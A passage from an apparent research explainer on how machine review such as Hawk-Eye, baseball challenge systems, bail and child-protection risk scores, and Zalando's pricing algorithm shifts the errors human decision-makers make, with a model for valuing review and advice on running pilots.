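| No recommendation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 250 |
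| Recommendation, no penalty | 0.75 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 125 |
| Recommendation with penalty | 0.75 | 0.125 | 102 | 39 | 141 |
| Judge always follows it | never detains | always detains | 125 | 125 | 250 |

The recommendation halves the judge's errors when the judge combines it sensibly with the evidence from the courtroom. Adding the penalty cuts mistaken releases by more than a third but raises needless detentions by more than 60%, so total errors rise. A judge who is too afraid ever to contradict the algorithm makes as many errors as a judge with no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in less tidy cases a recommendation can even be worse than none.

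They suggest designing the algorithm to recommend the option that is hard to refuse less often than it otherwise would, or to answer "don't know" when it is unsure. In this model, a "don't know" gives the judge less information but lets them decide without a default.

### Why nobody can count the errors

Testing such a model on real judges is difficult because of the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them miss court or are arrested again. Nobody knows what the other 300 would have done. If 30% of them would have missed court or been rearrested, the judge detained 210 people needlessly and has a d' of about 0.8. If 60% would have, the judge detained 120 people needlessly and has a d' of about 1.6. The court records are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the judge is mediocre or good.

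When judges release more defendants, researchers can observe some of the missing outcomes. If a new recommendation leads the judge to release another 100 defendants and 25 misbehave, researchers learn roughly how often people near the old threshold misbehave, but they still don't know how the 200 who remain in jail would have behaved. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, researchers can also compare strict judges with lenient ones, but they have to assume that the judges would rank defendants in roughly the same order.

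The problem affects the boldest claims about algorithms and bail. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no rise in crime. NBER reports that 90% of judges who could overrule an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. For both comparisons, researchers have to estimate how some defendants would have behaved if the judges had decided differently.

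Almog and colleagues mention two more difficulties that tennis avoids. A judge may have information that the algorithm lacks, so a judge who disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. In the decisions that NBER describes, judges could consider the details of the current charges and signs of mental illness, neither of which went into the score. People also disagree about how much risk justifies jailing someone, whereas nobody disputes that a ball touching the line is in.

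### Child protection: better targeting without a lower threshold

Social workers who screen reports of child abuse face a similar imbalance. Failing to investigate can become a scandal if a child is badly hurt, while a needless investigation upsets a family but rarely makes the news. Recording a risk score might therefore push them to investigate every high-scoring case.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a risk score in a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five child protection workers decided which reports to investigate, and for a random half of households they could consult a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and without using the new allegation. The teams recorded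 the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

Teams with access to the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They didn't carry out more investigations overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

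Hospital records make this evidence stronger than most, because hospitals treat children whether or not anyone has investigated the family. But the records don't fully solve the selective labels problem. If a child stays safe after an investigation, the investigation may have been needless or may have prevented harm, so Grimon and Mills can't count false positives and false negatives case by case. Their results suggest better discrimination between cases at an unchanged threshold, and don't show a general shift from one type of error to the other.

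Limited capacity may be part of the reason. Grimon and Mills note that the law, money and time limit how many families an agency can visit, much as the number of beds limits admissions to intensive care. Workers may also have had little fear of ignoring a high score, since consulting the score was voluntary and they faced no repercussions for not doing so. Supervisors had trained them not to decide by the score alone.

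The trial offers only indirect evidence on effort. The teams' discussions didn't become significantly longer or shorter, but their notes focused more on family structure and on what was new in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history, which left them freer to think about the current report.

The threshold for investigation may have shifted for Black children. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, some of the groups compared had as few as 23, and the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere.

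### Captions graded by ChatGPT

In bail and child protection, people saw the machine's advice before they decided. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an experiment by Almog and Martin, who also worked on the tennis study, and Lippman on what people do when a machine grades their work afterwards. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, and told about half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. With either grader, a caption earned a dollar if it was in the top 30% for its photograph, so a belief that one grader was more generous couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

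| | Human grader | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Score from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Score from human graders (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote more in less time and pasted text twice as often, possibly because they were getting help from another tool. They were faster because they pasted more often, since the two groups took about equally long when only pasted captions or only unpasted captions were compared.

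Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower marks to the group that expected ChatGPT to do the grading. Human graders liked longer captions, though, and without the adjustment for length they slightly preferred that group's work. Because the choice of grader affected caption length, comparing only captions of equal length removes part of the grader's effect.

The experiment therefore shows that people changed how they worked, and perhaps how much effort they made. It can't show a shift between error types, because a caption has no equivalent of a mistaken "in" or "out" call. Both graders also only monitored the work, without correcting anything.

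It separates people's response to a machine from their response to being checked at all, which isn't possible with the tennis data. Participants said a high score from a human would please them more than one from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). If criticism from a machine also upsets people less, officials should mind a reversal by a machine less than one by a human reviewer, at least when nobody else is watching.

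*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) supports the same conclusion, although neither experiment showed a machine's verdict to a crowd. Workers felt less fairly treated when a manager rated them below their own expectations, but this reaction was weaker when the manager was an AI.

### Blocking managers' discounts

In a setup closer to review, the online fashion retailer Zalando has an algorithm set the discount on each product and lets category managers, who know the fashion market, override it with a deeper one. The overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked some of the overrides.

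The first experiment blocked only the half of overrides that the company's forecasts ranked as least profitable. Over 15 days, prices on the affected products were 30% higher than in the control group and sales were 65% lower, but profit more than tripled. The second experiment covered all products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue on the products with overrides fell by 38%, with no clear change in profit. Blocking the half ranked as more profitable reduced profit, so the managers did have information that the algorithm lacked.

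The managers in the first experiment didn't know it was taking place, so they couldn't respond to the prospect of being corrected. This allowed a clean measurement of the corrections' value, but the experiment provides no evidence of a shift between false positives and false negatives or of a change in effort.

If the company blocked overrides permanently, managers would notice. They might propose fewer discounts, take less care over them, or learn which kinds get through. The system can block a discount that is too deep, but it can't catch the opposite mistake, when a manager wrongly leaves the algorithm's price alone. A manager who hates being overruled could therefore avoid it by never proposing a discount.

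### When only one side can appeal

Human courts have had this imbalance for much longer. In the United States, a convicted defendant can appeal, but prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. A higher court may overturn a conviction because the trial judge wrongly admitted prosecution evidence, but if the judge wrongly excludes such evidence during the trial and the jury acquits, no higher court can correct the mistake. A judge who dislikes being reversed therefore has reason to favour the defence in doubtful rulings.

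Unlike Hawk-Eye, an appeal court can overturn a correct decision. Suppose a judge sitting without a jury treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is above 90%. Suppose also that the appeal court overturns one conviction in ten, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The threshold rises to 91% if the judge dislikes a reversal as much as a wrongful acquittal, and to 95% if the judge dislikes it five times as much. One-sided appeals therefore have a large effect only if reversals are frequent or judges strongly dislike them.

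Some evidence suggests that judges mind being reversed. *What Do Federal District Judges Want?* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2012) found that trial judges published fewer opinions where the appeal judges above them were politically mixed, which made reversals harder to predict. This suggests a wish to avoid reversal, but it concerns which opinions judges publish, not which side they favour. *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance* (Klein and Hume, 2003) found little support for the idea that fear of reversal by the Supreme Court explained how appeal judges ruled on police searches.

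The fullest discussion of the idea is in patent law. An inventor can appeal when the US patent office refuses an application, but nobody in the case has a reason to appeal a grant. Masur (2011) argued in *Patent Inflation* that the office, wanting to avoid reversals, grants patents it would otherwise refuse. Rai (2011) replied in *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?*, questioning whether the office fears reversal that much.

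Many American state judges also face elections, and voters are more likely to punish leniency than severity. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that bail judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. A judge could lean towards detention at a bail hearing, where only releases can lead to a scandal, even if the same judge leans towards release at trial because only convictions can be reversed.

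Federal criminal procedure offers a possible test of whether judges act to avoid reversal. If the evidence is too weak, a judge can acquit the defendant either before the jury's verdict or after a guilty one. Prosecutors can't appeal the early acquittal, but they can appeal the late one, because a higher court can reinstate the verdict without a second trial. A judge who wanted only to avoid reversal would acquit early, but judges have a good reason to wait, since the jury may acquit anyway and spare them the decision.

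## How to value review when people respond to it

An organisation considering automated review can run the machine on past decisions, count the errors it would have corrected and compare the saving with the price. This test doesn't account for people making different errors, as they may, once they know a machine is reviewing them. Almog and colleagues checked how much this matters in tennis by calculating the saving twice, once from the errors officials made before review was introduced and once from the errors they made under it.

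### Two ways to calculate the saving

For each error type j, let E_j be the share of all decisions in which people make that error without review, and E′_j the share in which they initially make it under review. As before, q_j is the correction fraction. Let w_j be the loss from an uncorrected error, and k_j the remedy cost.

These are losses to the organisation, or to society if the organisation chooses to count wider harms. They differ from S_j and R_j, which are losses to the official. An official may dread having an "out" call overturned even if the reversal does not harm the tournament.

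A corrected error can still do harm, because changing the decision doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. For example, when an "out" call is overturned and the point is replayed, the player who was about to win it may lose. A defendant who wins an appeal may already have spent months in jail.

Under review, an initial error therefore has an average cost of

A_j = (1 − q_j) × w_j + q_j × k_j.

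The fixed-decision calculation assumes that people go on making the same errors. Each of these errors used to cost w_j and now costs A_j, so adding up both types (written Σ) gives

fixed-decision saving = Σ E_j × (w_j − A_j) = Σ q_j × E_j × (w_j − k_j).

The response calculation uses the errors people make under review:

response saving = Σ (E_j × w_j − E′_j × A_j).

The terms in E_j × w_j cancel when one saving is subtracted from the other, which leaves

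response saving − fixed-decision saving = Σ (E_j − E′_j) × A_j.

Each initial error that people stop making adds A_j to the value of review, and each new initial error subtracts A_j. Review is worth using if the saving per decision exceeds H, the cost per decision of running it, including reviews that uphold the original decision. H can also include delay, which is small in baseball. Defector's *For Now ABS Makes Good Theater* says a challenge takes at most 15 seconds and reports that challenges added about a minute to the average game in the league's spring-training study.

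### The saving per 100 close calls

The table shows both calculations for balls landing within 100 mm of a line. Both use the measured share of mistaken calls that were corrected under review, which was 33.8% for mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% for mistaken "out" calls.

| Per 100 calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Errors left, fixed-decision calculation | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
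| Errors left, response calculation | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

If both errors are equally bad and remedies are free, review removes 3.68 errors under the fixed-decision calculation and 4.86 under the response calculation. Accounting for the response therefore justifies spending about 32% more on review, even though Hawk-Eye has fewer errors to correct (3.45 instead of 3.68) because officials make fewer to begin with.

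The gap can widen when overturning a call doesn't undo all of its harm. Suppose an overturned "out" call still does half as much harm as one that stands, while an overturned "in" call does none. The benefit of review falls to the equivalent of 2.79 errors if officials' decisions are held fixed and 4.19 if officials respond to review, so counting their response now justifies 50% more spending. The fixed-decision calculation misses the awkward replays that the tournament avoids when officials make fewer mistaken "out" calls.

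Unequal losses can reverse the order. With free remedies, the difference between the two savings per 100 calls is

1.57 × w_out − 0.39 × w_in.

If a mistaken "in" call is at least about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the harm from the extra mistaken "in" calls outweighs the benefit of fewer mistaken "out" calls. The calculation that holds decisions fixed then overstates the value of review.

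### A $50,000 decision

Almog and colleagues estimate the cost of review from a 2007 Scientific American report that Hawk-Eye cost $40,000 to $50,000 per court per week. They take the higher figure and assume 25 matches a week with 25 close calls each, which gives 625 close calls at $80 each. The table shows how large the loss from a mistaken "out" call must be for review to pay for itself.

| | Fixed-decision calculation | Response calculation |
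|---|---|---|
| Equal losses, free remedies | $2,174 | $1,645 |
| Equal losses, remedy costs as much as the error | Never pays | $5,650 |
| Mistaken "in" call ten times as bad, free remedies | $386 | $435 |

In the middle row, correcting an error saves nothing, because the remedy costs as much as the error. Review can still be worth its cost if it leads officials to make fewer errors.

In the last row, the two calculations can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a tournament puts the loss from a mistaken "out" call at $400 and the loss from a mistaken "in" call at $4,000. The fixed-decision calculation gives a weekly saving of about $51,800, so the tournament should pay the $50,000, but the response calculation gives a saving of only about $46,000, so it should not pay.

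Ignoring how people respond to review can reverse a tennis tournament's decision about whether to buy it, but in this example that happens only within a narrow range of prices and losses. At a price of $40,000, review is worth buying under both calculations. At $50,000, with the loss from a mistaken "out" call still at $400, the calculations disagree only if the loss from a mistaken "in" call is between about $3,850 and $4,420.

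### How much the assumptions matter

The 32% depends heavily on error rates that aren't adjusted for differences between the tournaments. After adjustment, the fall in officials' initial errors is smaller and could be zero. If total initial errors had stayed at 13.88 and only the mix had changed to the one seen under review, the response would have justified only 4% more spending. The order would also have reversed much earlier, once a mistaken "in" call was about 1.2 times as bad as a mistaken "out" call.

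The shift from one error to the other on the closest balls, which is the better-supported part of the tennis result, therefore contributes little to the 32%. The published totals also aren't enough to calculate a confidence interval for the savings. That would require separate counts for each tournament, because calls at the same tournament tend to resemble each other.

Both calculations also hold the correction fractions fixed, although players could learn to contest "in" calls more often. A small change would alter the advice in the $4,000 example, where review would pass the response test if it corrected 36.4% of mistaken "in" calls instead of 33.8%. An organisation that hasn't yet tried review has an even harder problem, because it has to guess the correction fractions.

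Almog and colleagues assume that Hawk-Eye never overturns a correct call. That is nearly true in tennis, but most machines are less accurate. If review wrongly overturned 1% of correct calls, it would add about 0.9 errors per 100 calls, reducing the saving from 4.86 to about 4.0. People may also respond differently to an unreliable machine, since they can blame it for a reversal. The right answer can also be partly a design choice, as *Inside Baseball* shows with the strike zone.

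Someone also has to choose the losses, because data on errors can't determine them. The ten-to-one ratio in the example is illustrative. Almog and colleagues cite a medical paper by Mallett and others (2012), who stress that the relative harm of a missed disease and a false alarm depends on the clinical setting and on whose perspective counts. They also cite *In re Winship*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case in which Justice Harlan tied the standard of proof in criminal trials to the relative harm of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

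An organisation doesn't need exact figures, though. It can calculate the ratio at which the advice changes and ask the people affected whether the true ratio is higher or lower. They should answer before seeing the results of a trial, or they may pick the ratio that supports the decision they already favour.

### Predicting a system that nobody has tried

The response calculation can value only a system that people have already worked under. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) try to predict how untested systems will perform. The systems they consider either let the machine decide a case or pass the case to a person with some of the machine's information.

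Their method depends on one curve, V(x), which gives the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated probability x from the machine. They assume that this chance depends only on x, not on how the designer chose what to reveal. Given the curve and the distribution of the machine's probabilities, they can calculate the accuracy of any system of this kind without modelling people's effort or biases.

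They estimated the curve by having 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. People were right 62% of the time when the machine's probability was 50%. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the machine. The best system should therefore automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested this system and four others on 2,000 new participants. They had predicted an accuracy of 75.1% for the best system, and it achieved 74.9%. Their largest error was for people working without the machine, who were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%. Statements that were easy for the machine were probably easier for people too, and the method doesn't allow for this.

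This is a stricter test than fitting a model to past data, because people can respond to a new design in ways its designer didn't foresee. Agarwal and colleagues cite an attempt at the US Air Force Academy to raise students' performance by choosing their squadron peers. It failed because the design didn't account for the groups students formed among themselves.

The method can't yet value review because it excludes systems that ask for the person's judgement first, and under review the person always decides first. It excludes those systems because people might report strategically. Line judges also see no probability from the machine. They respond to the chance and consequences of being overturned, so a similar method for review would need to relate each error rate to the correction fractions and the remedies. Tennis provides data on that relationship for only two cases, no challenges and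 one set of challenge rules. A league could try two sets of rules, use the private-cost model to predict the errors under a third, and then test the prediction.

The fact-checking study also considers letting the machine make every decision, an option missing from both tennis calculations. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly alone and that the best combination with people would reach 86.7%. If Hawk-Eye is always right, letting it call every ball would remove all 13.88 errors per 100 close calls, nearly three times as many as review did. An organisation that compares review only with doing nothing may overlook full automation, which could be better unless the people affected prefer to keep human decisions, as in baseball.

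### Which cases to review

A machine that reviews only one kind of decision, such as the discounts that managers proposed at Zalando, can correct only one kind of error. If people dislike being overruled, the machine should also lead them to make fewer errors of that kind and more of the other.

Profit on the affected products rose when Zalando blocked only the least promising discounts, which is the best evidence for reviewing the decisions most likely to be wrong. The company's experiments covered more than 700,000 products, according to *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary of the research. But Huelden and colleagues measured the value of this selective correction without any response from the managers.

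The designer also has to decide how sure the machine must be before it overturns a decision. Let p be the probability that the decision is wrong, and v the loss from overturning a correct one. By the usual threshold rule, overturning is cheaper when

p > v / (v + w_j − k_j).

If an uncorrected error and a wrong reversal each cost $1,000 and the remedy is free, the machine should overturn any decision that is more likely wrong than right. If the remedy costs $800, the machine should be at least 83% sure the decision is wrong before overturning it.

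During a pilot, the organisation should store the person's initial decision and the machine's verdict for every case, including those the machine doesn't review. Otherwise, errors that people have shifted into unreviewed cases will seem to have disappeared.

### Who may ask for a review

In baseball, batters challenge fewer of the wrong calls that hurt them than the fielding side does. Helping batters choose which calls to challenge should correct more wrongly called strikes, and umpires who dislike being overturned should then wrongly call fewer strikes.

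Giving batters more challenges might have little effect. Players challenged 5% of the 146,725 calls Lee and colleagues examined, all of which a team could have challenged. Teams with one challenge left were about as likely to challenge as teams with two, except when the call looked very likely to be wrong. Players' decisions followed the information they had at the time much more closely than the pitch's exact position.

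Better information may therefore help more than extra challenges. In Korea, where the machine calls every pitch, some teams have relayed pitch locations from the dugout with hand signals or a numbered board. An American league could test something similar by showing batters where earlier pitches crossed the plate.

For each initial call, the pilot should record who could have asked for a review, how many challenges they had left and whether they used one. The league could then check whether, when batters have better information, they win more challenges and umpires call fewer pitches off the plate strikes.

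### How to put an error right

If tennis officials lean towards calling balls "in" to avoid disputed rulings, automatically replaying the point after every overturned "out" call should reduce mistaken "in" calls and increase mistaken "out" calls.

The rule would lower R_out, the official's private cost, but it could raise k_out, the cost to the tournament, because a player who had hit a clear winner would unfairly have to replay the point. The designer has to estimate both effects.

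The evidence that remedies drive officials' behaviour is indirect. Officials adjusted more after a call was overturned than after a challenged call was upheld, and this extra adjustment was 4.9 percentage points larger for "out" calls than for "in" calls, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.363).

Tournament organizers who test the replay rule should record the initial call, the remedy, the time lost and an independent opinion on whether the opponent could have returned the ball. They should also keep first serves separate, because reversing an "in" call on a first serve usually gives the server a second serve instead of ending the point.

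### Whether to correct people in public

Public correction should reduce the type of error that review exposes most often, and may reduce both types if it makes people more careful. Both effects should be weaker when correction is private.

The tennis study can't separate the effects of publicity and reversal, because both began at the same time. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments on advice, which suggest that publicity can backfire. In one, people disregarded a machine's recommendations because of how they might look to others, even with no money at stake. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Neither experiment included reversals, so they are only a reason for caution.

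Publicity can also be valuable in itself. Lee and colleagues surveyed 32 fans of a league where the machine makes every call. The fans saw the chance to watch players judge when to contest a call as one merit of challenges. A tournament that sells tickets might count this enjoyment as a benefit, but a hospital would have no reason to.

To test how publicising corrections affects people's decisions, an organisation could correct every reviewed error but announce the corrections only on randomly chosen days, which staff know in advance. It should log each initial decision before anyone sees the machine's answer. It should also track who leaves, because those who most dislike public correction may resign first, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

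### What feedback to give

Overturned decisions are a biased sample of people's errors. A regular report on all their decisions, or on a random sample, would better show them whether they make too many false positives or too many false negatives for the threshold the organisation wants. It should reduce whichever error they make too often.

There is little evidence that single corrections teach people much, since baseball umpires' adjustments were no longer detectable by the next game. Even feedback on every case may not teach much. Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the right answer after each statement, and practice made them faster but hardly more accurate. But they were amateurs judging a few dozen statements on unrelated subjects, and umpires may be able to learn more from thousands of similar pitches.

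A pilot could give the full report to a random half of staff and compare the two groups' initial decisions at the start of the next shift, before any new reversals. The organisation can use the false positive and false negative rates together to tell whether the report moved people's thresholds or improved their judgment.

### Running a pilot

Whatever design it tests, an organisation needs to know which errors people make when the machine records their decisions but can't overturn them. A pilot can measure this by installing the machine at every site and switching on review at randomly chosen ones. The sites without review give E_j, and the sites with review give E′_j and the correction fractions.

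Random assignment, which the tennis and baseball studies lacked, should apply to whole sites or crews. If the organisation randomised individual cases without telling anyone which ones the machine would review, people would have to treat every case as if it might be reviewed, so their initial decisions would be the same in both groups.

The pilot also has to be large, because the response is concentrated in the hardest cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the one in tennis, from about 25% to 34% of balls just outside the line, a tournament would need roughly 435 such balls with review and 435 without. At the rate such balls occur in the tennis data, that would take about 180 matches in each group, compared with the 109 matches without review in the tennis study. The number needed would be higher still because calls by the same crew aren't independent.

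A short pilot could also miss much of the response. The shift in tennis looked larger later in the study, perhaps because officials needed time to adapt, but people in other workplaces may stop minding reversals over time. The organisation should therefore keep recording initial decisions after it adopts review, and repeat the response calculation with the new error rates and correction fractions before renewing the contract.
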